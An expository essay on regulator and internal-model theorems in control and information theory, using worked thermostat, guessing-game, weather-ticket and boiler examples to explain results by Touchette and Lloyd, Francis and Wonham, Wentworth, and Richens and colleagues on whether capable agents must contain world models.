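A controller can have information without using it well. Touchette and Lloyd analysed a controller that subtracts a noisy measurement from the quantity it measures. Suppose a room typically strays one degree from its target and the thermometer typically errs by one degree, so that each reading provides half a bit of information about the temperature. A heating and cooling system that corrects for the whole measured deviation replaces the room's deviation with the thermometer's error, so the temperature varies as much as before.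 Correcting for only half the measured deviation cuts the typical deviation to about 0.7 degrees, which reduces the temperature's entropy by the full half bit. In general, the right fraction is P / (P + N), where P is the variance of the room's temperature and N that of the thermometer's errors. Choosing it requires knowing the ratio of P to N, or finding the fraction by trial and error.

### A five-bit guessing game

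A game illustrates what an observer can infer from a regulator's success. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings, all equally likely, and a player enters a string of her own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

A blind player does best to enter the same string every time, such as 11111 (any string except 00000 will do). The computer then never outputs 11111, and it outputs 00000 two times in 32 instead of once. The entropy of the output is 2/32 × 4 + 30/32 × 5 = 4.94 bits, barely below the original 5 bits. A player who can see the beginning of the computer's string can copy what she sees and fill in the rest with 1s.

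| Bits seen | Chance that the output is 00000 | Output entropy (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3/32 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 5/32 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 9/32 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 17/32 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The Touchette–Lloyd bound limits the total entropy reduction to at most one bit per bit of information. People often summarize it as though it applied to each bit separately, but in the game the fifth bit by itself lowers the output entropy by 2.83 bits.

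The blind term in this game is 1 bit, although a blind player who faces all 32 strings reduces uncertainty by only 0.06 bits. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, a player who always entered 11111 would remove the full 1 bit of uncertainty. No blind player can do better from any starting distribution, because a fixed entry merges only two strings, itself and 00000. Anyone who sees the output can recover the computer's original string unless the output is 00000, which leaves two candidates and so at most 1 bit of uncertainty.

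So if an observer sees entropy fall by 5 bits, the player's entries must have carried at least 5 − 1 = 4 bits about the computer's string. The observer can conclude this without looking inside the player, but he must know the rules of the game, because the blind term depends on them.

Subtracting 0.06 instead of 1 and inferring at least 4.94 bits would be a mistake. A player who sees the whole string could copy it unless it is 00000, in which case she could enter one of the other 31 strings at random. The output would still always be 00000, but her entries would carry only 4.80 bits of information about the string. Because she chooses each entry after seeing the string, the strings that occur with a given entry are not evenly distributed as the original strings are.

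The inference is often weak. The player who sees four bits achieves a reduction of 2.17 bits, from which an observer could infer that she uses only 1.17 bits of information. The observer could learn more by changing the game. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the initial uncertainty is 4 bits and this player always guesses correctly, so the observer can infer at least 3 bits. Success is better evidence of information when blind action achieves little. If a wrong entry also produces a random string other than 00000, the blind term falls to zero, and the observer can infer all 4 bits that the player uses from the same 4-bit reduction.

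Failing, however, does not show that a player lacks information. If a player sees the whole string and enters its opposite, with every 0 and 1 swapped, her entries carry 5 bits of information about the string. Yet she never matches it, and does worse than a player who enters 11111 without looking.

### Information about how the world responds

Simply replacing entropy with utility makes the bound useless. Some combination of state and action produces the largest gain in utility, and a blind policy that starts in that state and always takes that action achieves it. No informed policy could therefore exceed the blind term.

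Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, found a different quantity that does work for rewards. It concerns how the environment responds to actions, whereas I(X; A) concerns the environment's current state. Their environment has n states and offers m actions in each. Every action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and an observer who doesn't know these probabilities treats every possible set of them as equally likely. A policy assigns one action to each state. Harwood and colleagues proved that learning which policy earns the most reward in the actual environment gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about that environment.

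The caretaker's card is a policy of this kind. With four states and four heater settings, there are 256 possible cards, and learning which one is best for a building provides 4 × log₂ 4 = 8 bits of information.

The proof is essentially a counting argument. Almost every environment has exactly one best policy, because a tie would require an exact numerical coincidence. Each policy is best in an equal share of environments. If "low" is the best setting in some state, swapping the effects of "low" and "high" there produces an equally likely environment in which "high" is best. Learning the best policy therefore identifies one of mⁿ equally likely possibilities, which gives n log₂ m bits of information. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, whether the agent adds up rewards over a fixed period, discounts later ones or averages over time, apart from a minor condition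 when there is only one step.

Harwood and colleagues assume that the agent sees the exact state, has no memory, never randomizes and acts exactly optimally. They also assume prior ignorance, and this assumption matters most. Their result covers other priors that stay the same when the actions are relabelled, but few people would think "high" is as likely to cool a building as to heat it. Anyone who knows better considers some policies more likely to be best than others, so learning which one is best tells them less. When there is only one best policy, the information it conveys equals its entropy under the observer's prior, which is at most n log₂ m. Harwood and colleagues' description of their figure as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal action needs therefore depends on the symmetric prior.

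Eight bits is also very little information about the building. Specifying how the building responds to every setting in every state takes 48 independent probabilities, and the best card only narrows down which combinations of values are possible. Someone can learn even this much from the card only if they know that it is optimal and for what reward. A caretaker can follow it perfectly without knowing either.

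### Regulation as compression

Entropy and mutual information require probabilities, which may be hard to supply for a single winter in a single building. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses description length instead. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a record x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print "20 degrees" ten thousand times, but a program that prints the temperature log of an unheated building might have to contain almost the entire log.

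Ruffini calls a regulator good if the record is simpler with the regulator on than with it off:

Δ = K(record with regulator off) − K(record with regulator on) > 0

He treats the world W and the regulator R as two interacting programs. The regulator contains a model of the world, in his sense, if knowing R shortens the description of W. The number of bits saved is:

M(W : R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

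His main theorem starts by giving every program a prior probability that halves with each additional bit of length. After someone observes the record x, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is limited, for some constant C, by:

P((W, R) | x) ≤ C × 2^(M(W : R) − Δ)

The inequality limits the probability of each pair of regulator and world separately, so it doesn't imply Ruffini's conclusion that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the two share little information. There may be so many pairs with little shared information that their combined probability is substantial.

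Earplugs are a counterexample. A long recording of street noise is hard to compress, while a recording made behind perfect earplugs is silent and compresses to almost nothing. The gap between their compressed sizes grows with the length of the recording, but M(W : R) can't be much larger than the length of the regulator's own description, which is short for earplugs. Ruffini's comparison of a regulator with the same regulator switched off doesn't distinguish earplugs from noise-cancelling headphones, but Touchette and Lloyd's comparison with the best blind policy does.

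Ruffini (2026), in the journal version of *The Algorithmic Regulator*, concedes in an appendix that a gap in a single run doesn't prove that world and regulator share information, and offers the probabilistic theorem as the remedy. No program can calculate K(x) for every record, but ordinary compression software gives an upper estimate, so he also suggests compressing the logs from runs with and without the regulator and comparing their sizes. This is an easy way to measure how much a regulator simplifies what happens. Using it as evidence that the world and regulator share information would require a third run, with the best blind alternative in the regulator's place.

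### Information without prediction

Ashby's law and the Touchette–Lloyd bound establish that some kinds of success require information about the state, but they place no condition on how the regulator organizes that information. In the guessing game, five wires running from the computer's chosen string straight to the player's input would produce a win every time. The wires carry all 5 bits, but nobody could use them to predict what the computer would output in response to a different entry.

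Suppose the rule changed, so that the computer output 00000 only when it received its string with every bit flipped. The wires would still carry 5 bits, but the output would be as unpredictable as if nobody were playing. An inverter on each wire would solve the problem, but nobody could work that out from the wires alone.

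## Feedback control and the internal model principle

A wall thermostat gets far less information than the wires in the guessing game. It receives only its own error, the gap between the room's temperature and the target. A regulator with only this information can still bring the error to exactly zero in the long run. Control theorists proved in the 1970s that to do so, it must contain a model of the disturbance, though not a replica of the room.

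### A room full of computers

Control engineers call the regulator a *controller* and the steered system the *plant*. Take a room full of computers, with a cooler and a target of 20 degrees. Let d be the number of degrees by which the machines would overheat the room if the cooler were off. The cooler changes the temperature by u degrees, with u negative when it cools. The error y, in degrees above the target, is then:

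y = u + d

The simplest controller cools in proportion to the error, u = −Ky, where the fixed number K is its *gain*. Putting this into the equation for the plant and solving for y gives:

y = d / (1 + K)

If the machines add 10 degrees and K is 9, the room settles at 21 degrees, 1 degree too warm. The error can't disappear under this rule, because the cooler would then switch off and the heat would return.

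Feedback alone needs a high gain to shrink the error, but a high gain can make the temperature swing more and more widely when the controller acts late. Suppose K = 9 and the controller works from a reading one step old. If the first reading is 10 degrees too warm, the controller applies 90 degrees of cooling, which leaves the room 80 degrees too cold, and the next correction is larger still. The swings die out only if K is below 1, and then more than half the disturbance remains. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, traces the mathematics of this trade-off to research at the Bell Telephone Laboratories, complete by the 1930s.

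*Integral control* removes the error altogether, even with the same delay. At each step, the controller changes its previous action by −ky:

new u = old u − ky

As long as d stays the same, the error changes by the same amount as u, so the next error is (1 − k)y. With k = 0.5, the error goes 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and on towards zero, while the stored value of u goes 0, −5, −7.5, −8.75 and on towards −10. The error shrinks towards zero for any k between 0 and 2. If k is above 1, the cooler overshoots at every step, and if k is exactly 2, the room swings forever between 10 degrees too warm and 10 degrees too cold.

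The stored value settles at −d, so anyone who reads the controller's memory can tell how much heat the machines give out, even though the controller has never measured it. The same rule works for a new target, because lowering the target to 18 degrees adds 2 to the error, just as 2 degrees of extra heat would.

Now suppose dust clogs the cooler and it loses a fifth of its strength, so that y = 0.8u + d. With d = 10, the final errors are:

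| Controller | Clean cooler | Clogged cooler |
|---|---|---|
| Measures d and sets u = −d | 0 | 2 |
| Proportional, K = 9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Integral, k = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The integral controller keeps increasing the cooling until its stored value reaches −12.5. It works with any cooler of strength b, as long as bk lies between 0 and 2. So the designer has to know roughly how strong the cooler is and, above all, that it cools. If someone wired it backwards, b would be negative and the error would grow at every step.

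### Disturbances that follow a rule

Suppose the machines work harder and harder, adding c more degrees at each step. The next error is now (1 − k)y + c, and it settles at c/k. With c = 1 and k = 0.5, the room stays 2 degrees too warm for as long as the growth lasts. The remedy is a second integrator, which stores a slope v:

new v = old v − my

new u = old u − ky + old v

With m = 0.1, for example, the error goes to zero and v settles at −1. The controller then lowers u by 1 degree per step even though the error is zero.

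If instead the machines run heavy jobs every other hour, d alternates between 5 and −5 around its average. The plain integral controller with k = 0.5 now does harm. Each correction arrives just as the disturbance changes sign, so the error swings between 6.7 and −6.7, which is worse than with no control at all. Reversing the signs in the rule cures this:

new u = −old u + ky

The next error is then (k − 1)y, so the error shrinks to zero for any k between 0 and 2. But this controller fails when the heat is constant. With d = 10 and k = 0.5, it would leave the room 13.3 degrees too warm.

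| Disturbance | What the controller stores | What it does while the error is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | A value | Keeps the value |
| Growing steadily | A value and a slope | Adds the slope at every step |
| Alternating | A value | Reverses its sign at every step |
| Smooth wave of known frequency | The state of an oscillator | Keeps oscillating |

Each of these controllers contains a generator of a whole class of disturbances. The oscillator can produce waves of any height and timing at its fixed frequency. None of the controllers contains anything resembling the room, and an autopilot that holds a ship on course in a steady crosswind could use the same integrator as the cooler.

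### What Francis and Wonham proved

Francis and Wonham published the *internal model principle* in 1976. It applies to linear plants, in which effects add up and stay in proportion to their causes. If a controller drives the error to zero and continues to do so after small changes in the plant, it must receive feedback of the quantity it regulates, and its feedback loop must contain "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals" (quoted in Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*). The exogenous signals are the external disturbances and targets. "Reduplicated" means that a controller which holds several quantities steady needs a copy of the model for each.

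The main idea of the proof is that the controller receives no input while the error is zero but must still produce the action that cancels the disturbance, so it has to generate that action itself. Something in the controller must hold a value if the disturbance is constant, or grow if the disturbance grows. In *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a graduate student at Conant and Ashby's old university reports that an engineering teacher there considered the result trivial. The student adds that the proof may only show one notion of "containing a model" to be equivalent to another. This is a fair caution about the word "model", since anything that keeps its position, such as a stiff valve, is enough for constant disturbances.

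The condition about changes in the plant excludes controllers that work only by luck. If a perfect wall separated the machines from the room, a cooler that never ran would leave no error, even though it contained no generator. If the wall cracked and let heat through, the idle cooler would fail. Bin and colleagues give a similar example, a system whose output is the same whatever the input.

The principle doesn't extend this tolerance to the controller's own generator. Suppose 1 per cent of the stored value leaks at every step. With k = 0.5 and d = 10, the room then stays about 0.2 degrees too warm, the same error that a proportional controller with a gain of 50 would leave. The principle requires an exact generator only if the error must be exactly zero, so a controller that is allowed an error of this size can do without one.

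The generator isn't a predictive model either. Its stored value and slope are enough to work out how much heat to expect in the next hour if the trend continues, but not how warm the room would get with the cooler at half power, because that depends on the plant.

The disturbance and the plant are harder to separate when the plant is nonlinear. If cooling rises with the square of the fan's speed, a smooth daily wave of heat requires a fan speed that follows the wave's square root. The shape of the action the controller must generate therefore depends partly on the plant. Bin and colleagues also report a proof that no controller with finitely many stored quantities can guarantee zero error when a nonlinear plant may change arbitrarily.

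Biologists use the principle to guess, from how a cell behaves, what it must contain. The bacterium *E. coli* swims at random when the nutrient level around it is constant, whether high or low, and moves in a directed way when the level changes. According to Bin and colleagues, the activity of a signalling protein returns to the same baseline at any constant level. In this account, the chemical state of a receptor serves as the stored value, and the protein's departure from its baseline is the error.

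The generator can be hard to spot. In a common type of cell circuit, a signal s raises an output y directly, but it also raises a substance x that holds y down. With all constants set to 1:

dx/dt = s − x

dy/dt = s/x − y

For any constant signal, x settles at s and y settles at 1. Although the circuit seems to have no feedback, because y doesn't affect x, the quantity z = y − ln x changes at the rate 1 − y, so it adds up the error over time. This integrator exists only as a combination of two substances, which an observer has to find by calculation. Bin and colleagues use the circuit to illustrate the mathematician Eduardo Sontag's version of the principle, which doesn't require dividing the cell into controller and plant.

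### Can error control be perfect?

In 1970, Conant and Ashby wrote that the success of error-controlled regulation "can only be partial". This seems to conflict with the behavior of the integral controller, which uses only the error and eventually reduces it to zero.

The two results concern different outcomes. Conant and Ashby count every outcome, including the hours when the room was 10, 5 and 2.5 degrees too warm. The internal model principle concerns only the error that remains in the long run when the disturbance keeps following the same rule.

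If the disturbance keeps changing unpredictably, the errors never stop. Suppose the heat from the machines rises or falls by 1 degree every hour, depending on a coin toss. An integral controller with k = 1 cancels all the heat it has already registered, so its error is always the latest change, 1 degree up or down. The outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. No controller that works only from past errors can do better, because those errors carry no information about the next toss. A controller that used a meter on the machines' power supply could adjust the cooler as the heat changed, leaving no entropy in the outcome. Conant and Ashby had this kind of case in mind.

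A constant disturbance, by contrast, has only one unknown number, and once the controller has stored it, there is nothing more to find out. A disturbance that grows steadily has two, its level and its slope.

Even for unpredictable disturbances, acting on the cause is better only if someone has calibrated the cooler correctly. With the clogged cooler, the controller that measures d left a constant error of 2 degrees, which wouldn't affect Conant and Ashby's entropy measure. Using both kinds of control avoids both problems, because the power meter deals with sudden changes and an integrator, much like the cow's reserve reflex, removes whatever error remains.

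### Wonham's abstract version

The 1976 principle relies on linear equations, which describe few systems outside engineering. *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) restated it for abstract automata, which move from one state to the next by a fixed rule. Wonham's 2018 version uses only sets and functions. The whole system consists of the outside world, the controller and the plant, and its present state fully determines its next one.

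Wonham assumes that, from any starting point, the whole system eventually enters and stays in a *good set* of states, where the error is zero. He also assumes that, once the system is in this set, the state of the outside world determines the states of the controller and the plant. He compares the outside world to an orchestra and the other two to an attentive but passive audience.

Two more assumptions concern the controller. The first is that it is *autonomous* inside the good set, meaning that its next state depends only on its present one. This is how Wonham expresses error feedback, since a controller that responds only to error has nothing to respond to when the error is zero. The second is that the outside world is *detectable*, meaning that any two different states of it eventually lead the controller to behave differently.

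Each state of the outside world therefore has its own controller state, and the two change in step. If two outside states shared a controller state, an autonomous controller would pass through the same sequence of states in both cases forever, which detectability rules out. In the computer room, the stored value alternates between −5 and 5 as heavy and light hours alternate, so one can follow the machines' schedule by watching the controller's memory.

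Wonham also proves a version for plants that may change. There he derives the controller's autonomy instead of assuming it, but he needs another strong assumption, that changes in the parameters can bring the outside world and the plant into every possible state without affecting the controller's next state. It follows that the controller's next state can depend only on its present one.

### The assumption that does the work

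Most of the criticism concerns autonomy. A reader commenting on Harwood's explanatory post *The Internal Model Principle* objected that the theorem seemed to assume its own conclusion. The reply agreed ("That sounds about right") and added that Wonham takes the assumptions to hold naturally in working controllers. The objection is fair to the abstract proof, which takes only two steps once autonomy and detectability are assumed. Whether the theorem is interesting therefore depends on how many real regulators meet its conditions.

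Many controllers don't meet this condition. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, call autonomy "quite a strong assumption" and give the example of a controller that works from error in the presence of noise, with a target that includes some margin. It has to keep reacting inside the margin to avoid drifting out. In the computer room, whether the integral controller meets the condition depends on how the good set is defined. The controller is autonomous there if only an error of exactly zero is good, but not if anything within half a degree is good, because it continues to adjust while the room is a quarter of a degree too warm. Harwood (2025), in *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, considers treating small errors as zero, but doubts that this would work where small differences grow over time.

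Harwood also objects that the match between controller and world may be mere correlation. He imagines two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Their states correspond one to one and change in step, yet moving the hands of one has no effect on the other. On his reading of the theorem, each clock is a model of the other.

Wonham's 2018 version addresses this by requiring the whole system to reach the good set from every starting state. Two clocks that start five minutes apart stay five minutes apart, so they qualify only if one rules out in advance any disagreement between them. The integral controller, which is autonomous only while the error is zero, meets the requirement because extra heat produces an error that shifts the stored value until it matches the heat again.

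A bicycle's suspension is harder to dismiss. Thobani treats the ground under the front wheel as the outside world, the frame as the plant and the spring as the controller. The ground pushes on the spring, so the spring's length follows the height of the ground, whatever the spring's initial length. Thobani argues that, with suitable definitions, the spring meets Wonham's criteria for an internal model, although nobody would say it has a model of the road. A spring that yields differs only slightly from a valve that holds its position, so it is hard to count the integrator as a model but not the spring without a stricter definition of "model".

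The assumption that the outside world determines everything else is also open to question, and Baltieri and colleagues find it hard to motivate. Suppose the computer room has two coolers, each with its own integrator, connected to one thermometer. Both stored values change by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. Together the coolers always end up cancelling the heat, but how much each contributes depends on the initial stored values. Regulation is therefore perfect even though the heat from the machines doesn't determine the controller's state.

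Without this assumption, Baltieri and colleagues can still prove that an autonomous controller models the full system, including the plant and the controller itself. By "model" they mean a simplified version that moves in step with the original. This is a weak requirement, since a controller with only one state would satisfy it for any system. Wonham's detectability condition excludes such a controller when the outside world has several states.

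Harwood also points out that the controller needs to match the world only in good states. He thinks an agent that steers from bad states to good ones would need to model the bad ones too. The cooler is a counterexample to this for simple plants, because outside the good set it just changes its action by −ky.

### A Bayesian reading

Cognitive scientists often use "internal model" to mean a set of beliefs that a brain revises by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Baltieri and colleagues connect this idea to the control theorists' model by treating each state of the controller as representing a belief. The belief consists of all the states of the world compatible with that controller state, with no probabilities attached. When the stored value in the computer room is −5, the belief is that this is a heavy hour. When the value changes to 5, the belief becomes that this is a light hour, which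 is correct.

Baltieri and colleagues prove that every controller that satisfies the principle can be read this way, with beliefs that change consistently with *Bayesian filtering*, the method for tracking a hidden quantity that changes over time. This filtering is unusual because the observations make no difference. The controller is autonomous, so its next belief depends only on its present one. The beliefs in two different controller states also never overlap, so the controller can't go from "10 or 11 degrees of heat" to "11 or 12".

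These restrictions come from the good set. A real cooler does respond to a surprising temperature, but only in states that the theorem doesn't cover. Baltieri and colleagues also note that the same system can have many different Bayesian readings, so finding one doesn't show what a controller believes, or whether it believes anything.

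## Why pursuing many goals requires a predictive model

Every regulator described so far has had a single target. The cooler holds a room at 20 degrees, and the attendant brings a dial to 0. A regulator with one target only needs the right response stored for each state, but those responses are often useless for a different target. A regulator that won't learn until later which of many goals it must pursue has to keep all the information relevant to any of them. Several theorems published since 2021 formalize this idea.

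### Four weather reports

At breakfast, a shopkeeper hears one of four equally likely weather reports, which put the chance of rain at 5, 20, 60 or 90 per cent. In the afternoon, someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. By then, her only record of the report is the note she made. A ticket is worth buying if its price in pence is lower than the percentage chance of rain.

If the ticket always costs 50p, she can write "buy" after a report of 60 or 90 and "don't buy" after a report of 5 or 20. The note has two equally likely values, so it stores 1 bit, and nothing else in the report could improve her decision.

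Now suppose the ticket may cost 10p, 50p or 75p, and she doesn't learn the price until the afternoon.

| Chance of rain in the report | Ticket at 10p | Ticket at 50p | Ticket at 75p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| 20% | Buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| 60% | Buy | Buy | Don't buy |
| 90% | Buy | Buy | Buy |

No two rows are the same, so she needs a different note for each of the four reports, which takes 2 bits. If she used one note for both 60 and 90, the average chance of rain after that note would be 75 per cent, and buying a 75p ticket would gain her nothing on average. With separate notes, she could buy only after a report of 90 and gain 15p on average each time.

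The notes needn't mention rain. She could use four colours of ink instead, as long as she knew what each colour meant for each price. Which reports she has to distinguish depends on the decisions she may face. If nobody ever sold tickets at 75p, for example, the reports of 60 and 90 could share a colour, which would reduce the storage to 1.5 bits.

### Wentworth's theorem

Wentworth proved a general version of this in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, after repairing the 1970 result. A regulator first receives data X about the state S. It stores something about X in a memory M and loses the rest. Later it receives more data Y, which determine the "game", meaning how its action and the state combine to give an outcome. It then chooses an action using only M and Y. For the shopkeeper, S is whether it will rain, X is the report, M is the note and Y is the price of the ticket.

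The theorem has four conditions:

1. The regulator chooses the actions with the highest expected utility.
2. Information arrives in at least two parts, and the regulator has to keep the first part until it decides.
3. Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as it can without making any decision worse.
4. The games are varied enough. Whenever two values of X give different posterior distributions over S, at least one value of Y calls for different actions.

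Under these conditions, the memory is equivalent to the posterior. For any two values x and x′ of the first data:

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′)

The proof is about the regulator's whole plan, which lists the action it would take for every possible value of Y. Each row of the shopkeeper's table is a plan. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that every x has only one best plan.

Suppose first that x and x′ give the same posterior. Then the best plan is also the same, as in the repaired 1970 theorem. The third condition rules out a memory that distinguishes x from x′, because it would contain information not needed for any decision. Now suppose the posteriors differ. By the fourth condition, the best actions differ for some Y. The regulator sees the same Y in both cases, so M must differ for its actions to differ.

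Wentworth says the conclusion still holds when several plans are equally good. Using different plans for the same posterior would take extra storage, so the third condition again rules this out.

This result is much stronger than the 1970 one because it concerns something inside the regulator as well as its behaviour. Memories and posteriors also match one to one, so "isomorphic" is a fair word for the relationship.

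The conclusion depends heavily on the fourth condition, however, which amounts to saying that every difference in the posterior matters to some decision. Three prices are enough to separate four reports, but if a report could give any chance of rain, there would have to be possible prices between any two chances. The third condition is demanding too. If paper cost nothing, the shopkeeper could write down the entire broadcast, including the forecaster's name. Her notes would still determine the chance of rain, but they would no longer be equivalent to it.

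One commenter on the post concluded that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. The theorem makes this more plausible but doesn't prove it, because trained networks are rarely exactly optimal and may store far more than they need.

Even when all four conditions hold, the memory is only part of a predictive model. The shopkeeper's note gives the chance of rain but not what a ticket pays, and the theorem doesn't constrain how she stores the rules of the games. To predict the results of different actions, a regulator also needs to know how the world responds to them.

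### A model of how the world responds

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough goals must have this kind of knowledge. "Agent" is the usual word in machine learning for a regulator that pursues goals. The result applies to environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P, regardless of what happened earlier. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.

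Goals consist of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or being in a certain state at the next step. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, with no randomness. Its *failure rate* δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less:

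P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible P(success)

So if the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues proved that for any n greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

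If P is one half and the agent performs as well as possible, a depth of 51 guarantees an estimate within 0.1 of P, and a depth of 5,001 guarantees one within 0.01. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. For the same P, an agent that succeeds only a hundredth as often as the best possible one still allows an estimate within 0.1, provided it performs at least that well on all goals up to depth 5,001.

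The bound is less informative about rare events. For an event with one chance in a thousand and a depth of 51, it allows an error of 0.006, six times the probability. So if each press of an ignition button had a one-in-a-thousand chance of cracking the boiler, the theorem wouldn't guarantee that the agent distinguished this danger from no danger.

The complete set of transition probabilities is a predictive model, because one can use it to simulate any course of action. In a 2024 forerunner to this result, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in one environment, because only adaptation requires knowing which of two simultaneous variables affects the other.

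### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

The proof works by giving the agent a series of carefully chosen goals. Suppose an attendant looks after an old boiler whose ignition catches on 30 per cent of presses. The control panel also has a white and a black button, which do nothing. The questioner knows how the panel works but not the 30 per cent, and sets the attendant this goal:

*Either press white, then try the ignition ten times and have it catch at most k times; or press black, then try it ten times and have it catch more than k times.*

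If the boiler lights, the attendant shuts it off before the next try. He can't influence how often the ignition catches, so his only real decision is which button to press first, which amounts to a bet on how often it will catch. The goal has a depth of 21 because the first button press is followed by ten tries, each with two sub-goals: pressing the ignition and getting the required result.

| k | Chance of at most k catches | Chance of more than k catches | Better first button |
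|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Black |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Black |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Black |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | White |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | White |

The questioner raises k from 0 until the attendant first presses white. If the attendant is as good as possible, this happens at k = 3, the median number of catches. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives an estimate of 0.3, without the questioner needing to see the boiler lit.

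A less competent attendant gives a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, he may press white at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62. He may still press black at k = 3, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. At k = 4 he has to press white. The estimate can therefore be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. More tries narrow this range, because the proportion of catches varies less in a longer series.

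Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model. Richens and colleagues present this as completing a set of three problems. Planning derives actions from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from actions and a model, and their method derives a model from actions and goals.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of experience. Using questions of depth 50, they recovered the transition probabilities with a mean error of 0.157 from the agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 from those trained on 10,000.

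Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method still worked as long as the average failure rate was low. This suggests the method could also work on real systems, which usually do well at some tasks but very badly at others.

But the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents without an explicit model contain one, because Richens and colleagues built each of these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The questions seem to have recovered almost all of that model. Increasing the depth from 100 to 600 reduced the error for the most experienced agents only from 0.032 to 0.031. Those agents had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, and estimating a one-in-five chance from 100 tries gives a typical error of about 0.03. Most of the remaining error was therefore probably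 in the models the agents had learned.

### Short-sighted agents

The error bound gives no useful information about agents that can only pursue goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues proved separately that no other method can overcome this limitation. Even when such an agent is optimal at every goal requiring a particular result immediately after its first action, no procedure can bound any transition probability from its choices.

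Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from the agent's choices. In less extreme cases, a short-sighted agent still has to know which action is most likely to work. If the boiler had two ignition buttons, an attendant who wanted it lit at once would need to know which was more reliable. But he would press the same one whether they worked 30 and 20 per cent of the time or 90 and 80.

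Even a decision that involves no long-term planning can require a model. The shopkeeper makes a single decision about a single event, but she still has to distinguish four probabilities. Unlike the short-sighted attendant, she has a range of prices to compare the event with.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, made this distinction precise by using bets as goals. In the simplest kind, the agent bets for or against an event and wins if it is right. Even perfect bets of this kind don't always reveal the probabilities. Nayebi constructed two environments in which some events have different probabilities, but the best bet on each event is the same in both. Similarly, the shopkeeper should bet on rain whether the report is 60 or 90.

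The probabilities become recoverable if the agent instead chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are five lotteries, with chances of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. An agent that has heard the report of 60 prefers to bet on rain against the first three, and the fraction 3/5 gives the estimate. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average shortfall of δ from the best possible success rate, Nayebi's bound on the mean squared error of the estimates is:

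2δ + 1 / (4K²)

With one lottery and perfect choices, the bound is ¼, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.5, too large to be useful when estimating a probability. With ten lotteries, the typical error falls to 0.05. These bets work even when the event is only one step away. The boiler example needed long goals because repeating the ignition was the only way to offer the attendant a range of odds.

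The shortfall here is an average over many bets, so the agent may do badly on some of them. This gives a theoretical basis for what Richens and colleagues saw in their experiment, and Nayebi also proved an average-case version of their theorem. A good average can still include mistakes, because some lower it much less than others. Someone who bets against rain after a report of 90 gives up 89 per cent of the achievable chance of winning, but after a report of 55 the same bet gives up only 18 per cent. Good average performance is therefore strong evidence of knowledge only where one side of the bet is clearly more likely to win.

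We also can't recover everything about a system from its transition probabilities, even if they are exact. Suppose each of two ignition buttons works 30 per cent of the time. If one fails, we can't work out from these probabilities whether the other would have worked on that occasion.

### Agents that toss coins or can't see the state

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never randomizes and always sees the current state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

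For agents that randomize, the failure rate must be below one half. An attendant who chose between white and black by tossing a coin would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible attendant, so he would meet a failure rate of 0.5 while knowing nothing about the boiler. Below that limit, one can still recover the probabilities by finding the value of k at which the agent starts to favour white. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound becomes looser as the failure rate approaches one half.

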